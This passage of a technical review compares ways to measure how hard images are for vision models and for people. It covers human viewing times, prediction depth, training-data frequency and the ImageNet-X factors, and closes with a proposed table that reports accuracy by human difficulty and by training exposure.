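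Cropping weakens the comparison with ObjectNet. Mayo and colleagues cropped every image to the object because people can't move their eyes during a short flash. This removes clutter, which is part of what makes ObjectNet different. *How hard can it be?* (2017) had used a measure that keeps the clutter. It measured the difficulty of 11,540 everyday photographs by how long online workers took to answer whether each one contained an object of a given class.

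Viewing times are noisy too. If 40% of people can recognise an image at some duration, there is a 29% chance that at least four out of seven will get it right, and the image will seem easier than it is. Slow monitors add to the error. On 200 of the images, volunteers in a laboratory were only half as accurate at 17 milliseconds as people working at home, whose screens had probably shown the image for about twice as long. At ten seconds, the laboratory volunteers were almost 100% accurate. Most images that need a long look are therefore not ambiguous or mislabelled, so viewing time is a cleaner measure than selection frequency.

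### Which images models get wrong

Measures that rely on models cost far less. One is the number of models that misclassify an image. According to Mayo and colleagues, Meding and colleagues found in *Trivial or impossible* (2022) that there were many images every model they tested classified correctly and some that every model misclassified, and that people could predict which were which.

The study by Shankar and colleagues shows that the number of models that misclassify an image can be a poor measure of how hard it is for people. All 72 of their models misclassified the same 27 photographs, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail, whereas people missed only animals. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were misclassified by every model and every person. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern on altered images. Most models, even ones trained in quite different ways,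 made mistakes that were similar to each other's but different from people's.

Models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same photographs. Andreassen and colleagues found that a model trained on other data can correctly classify some images that every standard ImageNet model misclassifies.

Item response models, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from a table of right and wrong answers, don't avoid this problem by themselves. The toy model of Recht and colleagues has the same form, with one skill $s_m$ per classifier and one difficulty $t_i$ per image. To describe ImageNet-R, it needs a further term $u_{im}$ for how unfamiliar image $i$ is to model $m$:

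$$P(\text{model } m \text{ is right about image } i) = \Phi(s_m - t_i - u_{im})$$

Suppose ten models with skill 0.5 classify an easy drawing with $t_i=-1$. Models trained on drawings have $u_{im}=0$ and a 93% chance of being correct. Models trained only on photographs have, say, $u_{im}=2$ and a 31% chance. The ten models' average accuracy on the drawing is then 37% if nine of them were trained only on photographs, and 87% if nine were trained on drawings. An analysis without $u_{im}$ would call the same drawing hard in the first case and easy in the second.

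Measured errors also depend on the labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining answers counted as mistakes for a few top models on ImageNet photographs with several accepted labels, and found that nearly half were correct. As models improve, the images that they all appear to get wrong therefore increasingly include ones with incomplete labels.

Other measures use the internal workings of a single network. *Prediction depth*, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the earliest layer at which the network's answer matches its final one. The idea is that easy images need less processing. A related measure is how early in training the network learns an image. Unlike a count of one network's errors, both measures give a value even for images that the network classifies correctly.

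Mayo and colleagues computed these two measures for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared them with viewing time. They added a third measure, the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network fail. Images that people recognised slowly tended to have greater prediction depth, to take the network longer to learn and to need a smaller change to make it fail. But a classifier using all three measures predicted the correct band of viewing time, out of three, for only 47.7% of images. They write in the introduction that the three measures explain about half the variance in difficulty, which doesn't follow from this result.

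These measures depend on the network's training data. According to Mayo and colleagues, model-based measures make ObjectNet look much harder than ImageNet, although people find the two about equally hard. In a network trained only on photographs, the prediction for a clean drawing would presumably become fixed in a late layer, or become fixed early but be wrong. Prediction depth could still be useful for studying how a particular model processes an image, as long as researchers don't treat it as a property of the image.

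### How much similar data the model has seen

Researchers can measure unfamiliarity directly from the training data instead of inferring it from mistakes. The simplest measure is how often a concept occurs there. Udandarao and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* and found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many examples as the one before.

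The difficulty of a rendition seems to depend most on how often the training data shows the object in that style. The frequency of the object alone isn't enough, because a collection can contain a million photographs of lighthouses and no cartoons of them. Nor is the frequency of the style, since Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP gained nothing from sketches of other DomainNet classes but a good deal from sketches of the tested ones. How often the two occur together is much harder to count. A search of the captions for "lighthouse" and "cartoon" would miss every cartoon whose caption doesn't mention the style.

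Nearest-neighbour similarity doesn't need captions, but it depends only on the closest training image. Neither measure shows whether the model learned anything from the training images that the measure identifies.

Objects that are common in the training data may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as a distinctive shape, so a correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy would rise with more examples. Controlled training runs, such as those with and without renditions in the training data, give better evidence, but few groups can afford many of them.

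### Pose, background and other named factors

None of these measures shows what is unusual about an image. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators label all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for 16 factors, including pose, background, lighting, texture and style. An annotator saw each photograph beside three typical ones from the same class, ticked the factors that differed and wrote a description of the differences. Because the annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of the photographs, the analysis mostly uses one main factor per photograph, the one closest to the written description.

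For each factor, the team calculated how a model's error rate compares with its overall error rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, objects hidden behind others, and unusual subcategories such as rare breeds. At a ratio of 2.1, the model gets about 34% of images with that factor wrong, compared with 16% of all images. The 2,200 models compared had largely the same weak points, despite different architectures and training methods.

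The factor labels have several weaknesses, so that consistency is not enough to treat the factors as objective sources of difficulty. A ResNet-50's confidence determined which photographs counted as typical, so "unusual" partly means unusual to an ImageNet model. Only one person labelled each photograph. ImageNet's own labels are also less accurate on the same factors where the models are less accurate, so some of the apparent difficulty may come from incorrect ImageNet labels.

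Choosing one main factor for each photograph creates another problem. A photograph gets "pose" as its main factor when little else about it stands out, and the pose may differ only slightly from the typical ones. ObjectNet includes objects rotated much further. Most models have a low error ratio for pose, but this may not mean that unusual poses are easy.

Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between the ImageNet-X factors and viewing time. A picture of a dog lying on its back in the snow, for example, differs from a typical dog picture in pose and background, but people may still recognise the dog at once.

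The effects of these factors also depend on the training data. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, measured effective robustness separately for ten of them, with overall ImageNet accuracy as the reference. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's own data, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION pairs followed the same trend, so the difference seems to come from the source of the images rather than their number. The same photograph with an unusual background can therefore be harder for one web-trained model than for another.

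### The case for each kind of measure

Mayo and colleagues argue for a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model. Models change much faster than datasets, and a test whose difficulty was tuned to one model may be easy for the next or hard for reasons peculiar to the old one, as happened with ImageNet-A. Viewing times measured in 2023 will still apply to the same images after today's models are obsolete, and they can be used even when a model's training data is secret. Test makers who know the viewing times in advance can deliberately add hard images. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of measured performance on ImageNet and ObjectNet comes from images that people find easy.

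However, a measure of this kind doesn't predict how well a given model will perform. People easily recognize a clean drawing of a fox, but a ResNet-101 misclassifies most of ImageNet-R. Anyone who wants to use that network on drawings needs to know how many drawings it was trained on.

How difficult people find an image also depends on what they have seen before. People have spent years looking at drawings, which is a kind of matched training, and they do badly on dog breeds they have never learned. Some of their difficulty with LAION-C was probably unfamiliarity too, since nobody had practised on its distortions. Human difficulty is best understood as a fixed standard that is useful but not neutral, because it reflects ordinary human experience.

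The relative measure matters more for the argument about CLIP, which concerns whether web-trained models recognise kinds of pictures they haven't seen. Viewing times don't measure this, but interpreting the results still requires knowing how hard the images are for people. If a model fails on a rare kind of image, its training data may have included too few examples, or the image may be one that people can hardly recognise either.

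### What reporting both would require

A test could give each image one value for human difficulty and a separate exposure value for each training set. Researchers could then report accuracy in four groups:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the training data | Basic competence | Difficulty without unfamiliarity |
| Rare in the training data | Generalisation to new kinds of image | Both at once |

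An image is in the same column of the table for every model, but its row can differ between models. A typical drawing from ImageNet-R would be in the bottom left for a supervised ImageNet model and in the top left for a model trained on LAION-400M. Comparing the two models' overall scores on ImageNet-R would then mean comparing the first model's generalisation with the second model's basic competence, and the table would show this.

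Each image would need enough human judgements to keep noise from distorting the difficulty groups. Mayo and colleagues used 42 per image, which would mean 1.26 million for all of ImageNet-R, six times as many as they collected. Measuring a sample would be much cheaper, and they put the cost for a few hundred images at some hundreds of dollars. But comparing models within groups takes more images than describing a dataset does, because a model with 70% accuracy on a group of 250 images has a margin of error of nearly six points, compared with about three for a group of 1,000.

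When Engstrom and colleagues matched photographs using five annotators, those annotators' judgements overestimated the true selection frequency by two to three points compared with other people's judgements. This suggests that the people whose answers sort the images into easy and hard should not also supply the human accuracy for each group. The images should also keep their clutter if the models will see it.

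Calculating the exposure values would require a searchable copy of the training data and a count of how often each object appears in each style. LAION-Rendition and LAION-Natural already separate the styles, though imperfectly, and matching captions against class names would give a rough count of the objects. Checking a few hundred images by hand could show how many the search misses. Retraining without the relevant images for a few of the groups would strengthen the evidence further, because a count alone can't show that the model used those images.

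For models with secret training data, outside researchers could fill in only the columns. The developers could fill in the rows without publishing the data, by running the same search and releasing the counts. OpenAI did something similar in 2021 when it published the results of its check for copied test images.
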